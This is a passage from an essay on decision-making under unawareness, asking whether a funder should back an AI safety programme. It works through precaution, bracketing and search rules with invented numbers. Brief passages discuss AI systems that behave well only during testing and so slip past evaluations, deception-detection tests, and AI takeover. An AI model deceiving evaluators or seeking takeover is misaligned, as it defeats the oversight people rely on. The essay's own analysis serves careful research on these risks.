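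The two rules lead to the same choice if the funder has to decide today, but they may lead to different choices if she can wait. Suppose that d is zero, that the programme removes a hundredth of the takeover risk, and that the money would do 0.0006 of good elsewhere. Funding the programme now would gain 0.0008 − 0.0006 = 0.0002. If she waits for the discovery, the programme will be worth either 0.0004 or 0.0012, and she can choose to fund it only if it is worth 0.0012. The expected gain from waiting is therefore (0.0012 − 0.0006)/2 = 0.0003. If she were sure that the odds would stay at nine to one, she would gain nothing by waiting rather than acting now.

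A similar principle applies to preferences. If she predicts that a discovery alone will make her prefer not to have funded the programme, she should not prefer to fund it now. Someone who violates this principle would pay to stop her more aware self from changing course. Steele and Stefánsson contrast her with a man who has a vasectomy while he still remembers the sleepless nights of raising toddlers. He can reasonably bind his later self, because he remembers what another child would involve more vividly now than he will later.

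### Unknowns that differ between options

In Karni and Vierø's 2017 model, every unknown consequence has the same value, whichever action leads to it. This makes d zero by assumption if a funder gives the catch-all the same probability under both options. Vierø (2022), in *Lost in objective translation*, drops the equal-value assumption because people expect different surprises from different actions. They might expect pleasant surprises from using AI to read medical scans and unpleasant ones from using it in war.

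One of Vierø's examples involves two vaccines with identical scientific descriptions. Someone prefers the first vaccine to no vaccine, and no vaccine to the second, because she expects any unknown side effect of the first to be good and any unknown side effect of the second to be bad. An observer who records both as "vaccine" will conclude that she prefers a vaccine to no vaccine and no vaccine to a vaccine, which looks irrational only because the observer has merged two options that she distinguishes.

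The observer's list of states is too short for the same reason. With two actions and three results (healthy, sick or something new), there are nine ways the actions could turn out. If the person divides "something new" into good and bad surprises, there are sixteen. The observer can verify that something new happened but not how she expected to feel about it. Vierø therefore keeps the shorter list and lets the value of the unknown depend on both the action and the state:

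value of an action = Σ over states of P(state) × [value of its known results + P(something new) × value of the unknown for that action in that state]

Here the probability of something new is the probability that the action leads to it in that state. Vierø proves that if a person's preferences satisfy eight conditions, a formula of this kind represents them. An observer can test whether the person has more than one kind of unknown in mind by offering her two actions with the same known result in every state except one, where both lead to something new. If she prefers one of the actions, she has more than one kind in mind. But the observer can't tell from her choices whether she has two kinds in mind or twenty, because a mixture of the best and worst kinds can represent any kind ranked between them.

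If the funder values the unlisted futures at 0.49 on average with her programme and 0.5 without it, d is −0.01 and the programme is worse by 0.0012. Vierø's model permits this judgement, but also the opposite one. To defend either, the funder needs evidence about which option is more likely to bring bad surprises.

### The case for precaution

Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, consider decisions in which most surprises are bad. In such decisions, an analysis that includes only the known risks makes poorly understood projects look better than they are. They illustrate this with a project that might cause unforeseen environmental damage and a study that would reveal the danger. In a version with invented numbers, the project brings a benefit of 10, and the manager thinks it has a 50% chance of causing damage of 4, so she values it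 at 8. She does not know that there is a 30% chance that any damage would be 60 instead of 4. The study costs 1 and would tell her whether any damage would be 4 or 60.

| Rule | Expected value to someone who knows everything |
|---|---|
| Approve the project without a study | 10 − 0.5 × (0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 60) = −0.4 |
| Reject the project without a study | 0 |
| Do the study, and approve only if the damage would be 4 | 0.7 × 8 − 1 = 4.6 |

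By the manager's own figures, the study is a waste of money, so she will approve the project without it. A strong precautionary principle excludes any plan open to bad surprises if a safe alternative exists. This would stop her from approving the project, but it would also rule out the study, because she would lose 1 if the study revealed a serious danger. Grant and Quiggin prefer a modified principle that allows a risky plan if it includes a fallback that limits the loss. They show that it does better than the strong principle when a bad surprise is less likely than not.

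The manager cannot calculate these expected values herself. Grant and Quiggin offer the principle as a rule of thumb she can follow based on her experience with similar decisions. Only someone who knew all the possibilities could confirm that following it is worthwhile.

When one party proposes a project and another approves it, precaution also puts the burden of proof on the party best placed to look for the danger. If a company receives the benefit of 10 and other people bear the damage, it has no reason to pay for a study that might block the project. But if a regulator rejects every project that comes without a study, paying for one gives the company an expected profit of 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6, compared with nothing otherwise.

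Steele and Stefánsson object that expecting bad surprises is too crude if applied to a broad class of decisions. They recommend narrower comparisons. People who change careers, for example, may find some surprises moderately good and others moderately bad. The funder would have to decide whether her programme is more like a new technology or more like the safety measures that engineers have added to old technologies.

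A more basic objection is that doing nothing also has unforeseen consequences. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Beyond the precautionary principle* (2003) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between, because each creates some risk. In *Precautions & nature* (2008), he counts at least twenty definitions of the principle. He accepts the weakest, under which a lack of proof is no excuse for failing to prevent harm, but that version gives no guidance on which harm to prevent first.

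Grant and Quiggin agree that the principle needs a "secure" option whose results hold no surprises. In the manager's case, rejecting the project is secure only by assumption. Refusing to spray the stratosphere leaves the planet warming, which may bring its own surprises. The funder has no secure option either, since the catch-all has a probability of 0.2 whether or not she funds the programme. A government that delays AI development doesn't have one either, because unused computing power might build up and less careful developers might catch up. Precaution can still favour an option that is less open to bad surprises, but the funder has to compare how open her two options are instead of treating inaction as safe.

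### Options missing from the list

Noticing a new option does not change the expected values of the old ones. Suppose the funder takes d to be zero, so her programme gains 0.0008 over doing nothing. If she then thinks of a second programme that gains 0.0028, the first is still better than doing nothing by 0.0008, but it is no longer the best use of her money. The people who chose hydropower over coal in Iceland in 1904 may have been right about those two options, though they had not thought of modern wind and solar power. Under some rules for making decisions with ranges of probabilities, a new option can also matter because a coin toss between it and an old option may be better than a third option.

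The funder can keep looking for better options, but looking takes money and time. A simple rule compares what she would get with and without one more round of search. Let g be the gain from her best option so far, p the chance that the search finds a better one, m the average improvement if it does, and k the share of her budget that the search uses up. If the gains are proportional to spending, another round is worthwhile when:

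(1 − k) × (g + p × m) > g

Say that g is 0.0008, m is 0.002, and a month of searching uses 5% of the budget. With a 10% chance of success, searching gives 0.95 × (0.0008 + 0.0002) = 0.00095, which is more than g, so it is worthwhile. The same is true for any chance above about 2%. If each unsuccessful month halves the chance, from 10% to 5%, 2.5% and then 1.25%, she should search for at most three months.

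Delay also risks superintelligence arriving first. Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year is about 3.3% a month. If the programme would be useless once superintelligence arrives, another month is justified only if the chance of success is above about 3.6%, so she should stop after two months. Her figures for p and m are guesses about things she has not thought of, although she could base them on how often earlier searches found something better.

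### Between building and stopping

Someone who compares only building advanced AI as fast as possible with stopping altogether leaves out the options in between. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei opposes a general pause, but his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing at the leading companies, place evaluators inside them, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

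Suppose that fast development has an expected value of 0.80 and stopping has 0.82. Stopping is then the better of the two. But if a third option, a paced approach, has an expected value of 0.85, stopping is not the best option, even though the first two values are unchanged. Showing that stopping is better than fast development is therefore not enough to show that anyone should stop.

Amodei's plan resembles Grant and Quiggin's modified principle, since developers would study each system before going further and the government could refuse to let them continue. The power to refuse protects people only if the tests reveal the danger in time. A system that behaves well only during testing would pass, and 60 to 90 days might be too short to discover the deception.

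David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, criticized Amodei's plan on other grounds. According to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026), he called it "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to control. Large companies can more easily afford evaluators and waiting periods than small ones, so the plan might protect them from competition. That is a reason to examine the plan's details, but it does not show that fast development would be better.

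In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. They claimed that the companies' leaders had in effect agreed not to compete when they publicly supported slowing AI development. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in *AI & Antitrust* (US Chamber of Commerce, November 2026) opposed a formal exemption for the industry but welcomed guidance from regulators. A waiting period required by law would be less open to this complaint than one the companies arranged among themselves.

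Pacing also has unlisted consequences. A rival country might use the waiting period to catch up, or a government might use its power over training for political ends. Adding pacing to the list of options improves the choice if its expected value is higher than that of the other options, but does not make that value easier to estimate.

### Whether learning and saving are safe

Someone who does not know what to do can learn more, save money or train capable people, and decide later, but learning more can do harm if others misuse the results. Free information cannot lower the expected value of a choice for one person choosing alone, because she can ignore it. AI safety research, however, is neither free nor private. Suppose a research project has a 60% chance of improving the funder's later choices by 0.002, and a 10% chance of helping AI companies build dangerous systems sooner, which would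 do 0.01 of harm. The expected gain is 0.0012 − 0.001 = 0.0002. If the chance of misuse is above 12%, the project's expected harm exceeds its expected benefit.

Grant and Quiggin propose a rule for funding research that may lead to discoveries nobody can predict. An organisation sets a research budget and chooses the research project that looks best on the known possibilities. The project can look worse than a safe investment, as long as the expected loss is within the budget. Their argument that this is worthwhile in the long run assumes that discoveries never make a project worse. That assumption suits much ordinary research, but it may not hold for work on AI risk, because early warnings about AI may have encouraged people to found the companies that now build it.

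If there is a one-in-three chance that superintelligence arrives within the year and makes the funder's money useless, saving it for a year is worthwhile only if waiting raises what the money can achieve by at least half. Training people is also risky, since someone who learns to make AI systems safer may take a job making them more powerful. These strategies keep more options open than an immediate grant does, but none of them is secure in Grant and Quiggin's sense, and the funder still has to compare their likely effects.

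dan.pandori (2026), in *The Learning Trap*, uses simulations to argue that acting is better than holding back, because acting is how people learn. Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the essay and the code. dan.pandori selected the line of argument, reproduced the results and entered the essay in the competition for criticisms of DiGiovanni.

In the first simulation, a program chooses 500 times among ten interventions and a safe option worth zero. About half of the interventions are harmful, and each use gives a noisy indication of an intervention's true value. The essay compares four kinds of program over 300 runs:

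| Program | Average total value |
|---|---|
| Uses precise probabilities | about 661 |
| Uses ranges, and picks at random among options it cannot rank | about 670 |
| Uses ranges, and takes the safe option unless an intervention is better on every estimate | 0 |
| Picks interventions at random throughout | near 0 |

The third program did not act in any of the 300 runs because its ranges were wide, and without acting it got no data to narrow them. The second program had the same ranges but went from eleven options it could not rule out to one. The difference between 661 and 670 is within the range of chance, so refusing to rank options had almost no effect on the result. The third program lost all the possible gain because it defaulted to the safe option.

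The second simulation removes the feedback. A program chooses once between two actions with equal and opposite values and never learns the result. Over 200,000 trials, acting on a best guess did no better than tossing a coin. The essay concedes that DiGiovanni is right about decisions of this kind.

The third model compares two policies. Staying in a familiar field yields 1 per step. Entering an unfamiliar field once reveals whether it is favourable, in which case it yields 2 per step, or harmful, in which case the visitor pays a one-time cost of 50 and goes home. The longer she has to use what she learns, the less likely the field has to be favourable for exploring to pay:

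| Number of steps | 10 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest chance of a favourable field at which exploring pays | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

Suppose a person can say only that the chance is between 0.15 and 0.9. With 500 steps, exploring is better across the whole range, so the person should explore even under maximality. The essay concludes that people who cannot rank single actions may still be able to rank long-term policies.

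DiGiovanni replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that the argument had never been a case for inaction, because it leaves people free to choose for reasons other than impartial altruism. DiGiovanni also pointed out that discovering some new considerations is much easier than discovering all the ones that determine whether an action does more good than harm. The third model depends on discovering all of them, because in it a single visit reveals everything that matters about the field.

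DiGiovanni's third objection is that nobody knows how much time is available. In the model, the benefit of exploring grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the choice depends on the expected number of steps. If the chance of a favourable field might be as low as 0.15, exploring is better only if that expected number is at least nearly 300. Someone whose evidence allows an expected number anywhere from 50 to 500 cannot rank the two policies. Assuming an endless future does not help, because it allows unlimited harm as well as unlimited benefit.

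dan.pandori answered that the remaining disagreement is about facts, namely how little people know about long-run effects and how hard it is to learn more. dan.pandori also asked what evidence could convince DiGiovanni that people can predict those effects. The question is fair, because DiGiovanni's argument depends on how poor our understanding is, and that could change.

The simulations also assume that mistakes are survivable. In the first, a harmful choice causes a small loss and the program tries again. In the third, the worst visit causes a loss of 50 and happens only once. The funder's mistakes may be survivable too if she is testing whether safety results change a company's release date, since she can run a small trial and stop. But if her first serious mistake helped to cause a takeover, she would have no further steps in which to use what she had learned.

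## Judging AI risk work by the consequences that can be assessed

The funder might do better to count only the consequences she can assess with evidence, such as whether people now alive survive the next few decades, than to keep trying to count every consequence of her programme, however remote. Even DiGiovanni, who thinks nobody can rank actions by their total consequences, accepts that people can often rank them by their local consequences.

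### When to trust a judgement despite unawareness

DiGiovanni trusts a local judgement when people understand the mechanisms that produce the consequences and have a record of success with similar problems. Both conditions hold for eating a sandwich. In such cases, surprises tend to be minor variations on what people expected, not complete reversals.

AI safety work partly meets these conditions. Suppose the programme develops a test for deception in AI systems. Researchers can train a system to deceive, see whether the test detects the deception, and repeat this many times. It is harder to predict what a company will do with the results, but managers, deadlines and competitors are at least familiar. The last step, from a corrected system to a lower chance of takeover, meets neither condition, because nobody has seen a takeover or watched a safety programme prevent one.

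DiGiovanni doesn't think a short timescale makes this step easier. The difficulty depends on how many unfamiliar paths events could take, and AI might speed up technology so much that the next ten years are as hard to foresee as the twentieth century was in 1900. Superforecasters' estimates of AI risk still differ by several orders of magnitude after long debate.

The narrower scope removes one problem. In DiGiovanni's model of AI control research, the worst total arose because a future run by benevolent humans might be worth less than one run by rogue AI. Someone who counts only people now alive doesn't need to settle which future is better. If a takeover would kill those people, it is worse for them than no takeover, so she only needs to ask whether the programme makes their deaths less likely.

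### The example in lives

Suppose that a takeover would kill all 8 billion people now alive and a good future would spare them. The programme's listed gain of 0.0008 is then 6.4 million expected lives. If the catch-all is true, the programme changes the expected number of survivors by 8 billion × d, so the whole comparison is:

total difference = 6.4 million + 0.2 × (8 billion × d)

The ranking reverses only if the programme loses more than 32 million expected lives when the catch-all is true, because 0.2 × 32 million = 6.4 million.

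The margin of 32 million lives is 0.4% of 8 billion, the same share of the stakes as before. The narrower scope therefore helps only if it lets her show that d is above −0.004. The programme cannot kill more people than there are, so d cannot be below −1, but she needs a limit 250 times closer to zero.

Counting release decisions would not provide it. In the release example, the programme lost its benefit if it raised the chance of release from 50% to about 50.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small in a standard trial, she would need to observe about 150,000 release decisions with the programme's results and another 150,000 without them.

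She would learn more from facts about how companies make the release decision, such as whether a contract fixes the date in advance. She would also have less to find out if the programme were more effective. If it cut the chance of takeover after release from 20% to below 10%, the total risk would stay below the original 10% even if release became certain.

These facts bear on a harm that somebody has described. For harms nobody has thought of, she could look at the record of similar programmes. Suppose that an unforeseen backfire could raise the probability of everyone dying by at most 10 percentage points, and that unforeseen benefits never occur. Then d stays above −0.004 as long as fewer than 4% of programmes backfire when something unforeseen happens. If the true rate were 4%, the chance of seeing no backfires in 75 such programmes would be less than 5%. Aviation or medicine might supply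 75 cases, but she would have to argue that a programme to control superintelligence resembles them.

### Bracketing

She could also decide that the consequences she is clueless about should not count. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a theory of choice called bracketing. Kollin and colleagues offer it as an account of what an altruist ought to do, not as a heuristic for maximizing expected value.

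Their first example is Mogensen's choice between funding bednets and funding a treat for a seriously ill child. In the version below, saving lives might exhaust natural resources, which would be bad for future people. The donor's probability that resources run out is 0.3 if she funds the treat and anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8 if she funds bednets.

| | Child at risk of malaria | Seriously ill child | Future people | Total |
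|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 10 | 0 | −70 to 35 | −60 to 45 |
| Wish | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The totals do not rank the two charities, but if she sets future people aside, bednets are better by 10 to 1. This result depends on where the range starts. Kollin and colleagues start it at 0.3 instead of 0.1, and bednets are then never better for future people than the wish. Under the paper's definitions, future people would then count in favour of the wish, and bracketing would recommend neither charity.

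The theory has two forms. In the bottom-up form, the donor considers each person separately, drops everyone for whom neither option is clearly at least as good, and adds up the rest. In the top-down form, she looks for the largest groups whose combined result is clear, and prefers an option if it is at least as good for all of those groups and better for at least one. Both forms favour bednets in the table above, but they can disagree. Suppose that the probability of some event X could be anything from 0 to 1:

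| | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A, if X happens | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Option A, if X does not happen | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Option B, if X happens | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Option B, if X does not happen | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Ben does better under A if X happens and under B if it does not. The reverse is true for Cleo. The bottom-up form leaves both of them out and favors A, because Ann is slightly better off under A. The top-down form starts with all three people and favors B, because B is better by 9 whether or not X happens.

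Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down form for this reason. An entry that shared second prize in the August 2026 essay competition defends the bottom-up form by arguing that altruistic reasons come from individual people and that only Ann has a definite complaint. DiGiovanni, one of the judges, moved somewhat towards that view. But anyone who cares equally about all three people knows that B does more for them, and it is hard to see why uncertainty about whether Ben or Cleo will benefit should outweigh that.

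The verdict also depends on how the donor identifies the people affected. Aldred and Tremlett quote an objection from Mogensen, who gives the name Twiggy to whoever would get 20 under option B. Twiggy would get 0 under option A, so A is certain to be worse for Twiggy. If the donor counts Twiggy and "the other one" instead of Ben and Cleo, everyone's result is clear, and the bottom-up form chooses B too.

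Real choices constantly raise this difficulty because they change who is born. One remedy is to divide the world into regions of space and time and ask how much welfare each would contain. Clifton, in an informal overview also titled *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), thinks regions are much more likely than persons to yield practical advice but do not seem to matter morally. DiGiovanni doubts that the best-motivated versions of bracketing will guide action at all. Buying bednets seems good for some far-future people and bad for others, and nobody knows how those effects balance.

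Both forms can also rank options in a circle, because each comparison may set aside different people. Suppose A is better than B by 1 for one person, and B is better than C by 1 for the same person, while the effect on a second person is unclear both times. Setting the second person aside ranks A above B and B above C, yet C may still be clearly better than A for the two people together. To avoid the money pumps that such circles allow, Kollin and colleagues first rule out any plan whose total consequences would at some point give the decision-maker a clear reason to abandon it, and they apply bracketing only to the remaining plans. They have no settled account of when to gather information that would change what the decision-maker sets aside. The funder would need one, since research is her main way of narrowing d.

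### Whether an AI disaster counts as near-term

Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours near-term causes, because people are generally more clueless about the far future. A commenter on Clifton's overview objects that this does not yet favour bednets over AI safety, since AI might soon kill the people sleeping under the nets. Someone replies that an AI programme must also lower the risk in expectation and help the beings who remain in the calculation more cheaply than the alternatives do. This person doubts that AI programmes lower the risk in expectation, or that they would beat the best work on animal welfare.

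The funder's figures show how much the conclusion depends on the first test. Suppose the programme costs $1 billion, which could instead save 250,000 lives through bednets at $4,000 per life. If d could be anywhere from −0.01 to 0.01, the programme's effect on people now alive ranges from 9.6 million expected deaths to 22.4 million expected lives saved. The funder is therefore clueless about its effect on living people too. The children the nets would save are clearly better off with them, so bracketing favours bednets.

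If evidence showed that d was above −0.003, the programme would save, in expectation, at least 1.6 million people now alive, more than six times as many as the nets. Bracketing would then favour the programme once the far future was set aside. Preventing a disaster in the next few decades counts as a near-term cause for this purpose only if she can put such a lower limit on d.

Bracketing does not automatically favor near-term work either. Clifton notes that saving poor people's lives may lead to more meat-eating and so more suffering on farms. A campaign that persuades people to eat less meat spares farmed animals, but it may also leave more habitat for wild animals, whose lives may be bad on the whole. If the combined effect is unclear, bracketing yields no recommendation, because the effects on farmed animals favor the campaign and the effects on wild animals count against it.

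### Judgements firmer than the argument

The philosopher Richard Chappell rejects the argument for cluelessness by denying its conclusion. In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026), he says that we can reasonably expect a nuclear war to make the world worse, and that this claim is more credible than DiGiovanni's premises taken together. The logic is sound. Someone who is 80% confident of each of three independent premises should be only 51% confident of all three. If the premises entail a conclusion that she is also 95% confident is false, her confidence in all three cannot exceed 5%.

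Chappell grants that it is often extremely hard to tell what would be best. But being clueless in DiGiovanni's sense means holding that nobody could realistically reach a reasonable verdict, however carefully they investigated, and Chappell thinks it is far too early to conclude that. He also argues that the evidence might support one exact credence even if we have no method for finding it.

He borrows another argument from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Someone cannot rank a mountain holiday against a beach holiday, even if one of them comes with an extra $20. The tickets are placed in two closed bags, one in each, and $20 is added to one bag. Hare thinks she clearly should take the bag with the money, although she knows that she will be unable to rank the two once she sees the tickets. If so, a preference can be justified even when she would not hold it if she knew more, contrary to DiGiovanni's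 normative premise. But as far as she knows, the bags differ only in the $20. The funder's options differ in more complicated ways, because she knows of specific reasons why her programme might backfire and other reasons why doing nothing might be worse.

A commenter on the essay imagines an opponent who thinks a nuclear war would be good overall because the survivors might be more peaceful and better prepared. The commenter asks why anyone should trust Chappell's judgement over the opponent's. Chappell answers that a sceptic can raise the same challenge to the belief that the past is a guide to the future, and that at some point one has to assess the claims themselves.

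DiGiovanni replies to such objections that a person can condemn obviously terrible acts without knowing their total consequences. Suppose that kicking a puppy does 1 unit of harm to the puppy but might lead a bystander to work harder at an AI safety job. Weighted by the small chance that this happens, the extra work would add or subtract 10 units of value. If the probability that the extra work does harm could be anything from 0.2 to 0.7, the expected value of the kick could be anything from −5 to 5, so an impartial altruist cannot rank kicking against not kicking.

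To avoid this result, DiGiovanni applies bracketing to moral theories instead of people. A person sets aside any theory that cannot rank two actions and follows the largest groups of theories that jointly give a clear verdict. "Follow your conscience" forbids both the kick and starting a nuclear war. DiGiovanni concludes that a firm conviction that such acts are wrong is not evidence against imprecise beliefs about their consequences.

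This explains why starting the war would be wrong, but it only partly answers Chappell, who is convinced that the war would make things worse. The extension also has a milder version of the counting problem. Virtue ethics could be counted as one theory or as two, one putting honesty first and the other loyalty, and the choice could change the verdict. Theories that permit best guesses about the far future may also dominate the rest, because much more is at stake under them. DiGiovanni is not sure that this would be a mistake, but thinks on balance that bracketing over theories favours near-term causes.

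Even if Chappell is right about nuclear war, the funder's problem remains. The principle that preventing mass death is good implies only that a good future is better than a takeover, which she already assumed in her table. Chappell also proposes that actions with good visible effects are more likely than not to have good effects in the long run, which is more relevant to what her programme does. If this holds for safety programmes, it is a reason to expect d to be positive. But it is only a default, and she would have to decide whether her programme is an exception, as levees are.

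### How fast influence fades

Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, models a different worry, that people can predict their influence less well the further ahead they look. He compares spending $1 million on public health, which buys 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on existential risk, which raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by 2 × 10^−14. He gets the second figure by assuming that all of humanity's labour over those thousand years could raise the chance by at least 1%, and that $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labour.

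Surviving the thousand years makes a difference only until what Tarsney calls a nullifying event. A later catastrophe might destroy civilisation anyway, or a new intelligent species might have replaced humanity if it had died out. If such events happen at a rate of r a year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). If humanity stays on Earth and produces a constant value v each year, and p is the change in the chance of survival, then:

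expected value = p × v × ∫ e^(−rt) dt ≈ p × v / r

Tarsney sets v at 6 billion years of healthy life a year. Work on existential risk then beats public health only if r is below 0.000000012, or one nullifying event in about 83 million years. If humanity settles other star systems, the value at stake grows roughly with the cube of time, and work on existential risk beats public health even with r as high as 0.000135, or one event in about 7,400 years.

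Uncertainty about these figures strengthens the case for work on the far future. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles space and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is one in a million or lower. Existential risk work then has at least 47 times the expected value of public health work. Tarsney concludes that the case for focusing on the long run holds for anyone who maximises expected value, but may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

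The models do not help determine whether d is positive or negative. Tarsney assumes precise probabilities, sets harmful side effects aside and uses a positive figure for p. Fading makes a benefit smaller but cannot turn it into a harm. If the programme's listed benefits and unlisted harms fade at the same rate, the funder's threshold stays at −0.004. If the benefits last 100 years on average and the harms 1,000, the harms count for ten times as much and the threshold moves to −0.0004. If these durations are reversed, it moves to −0.04.
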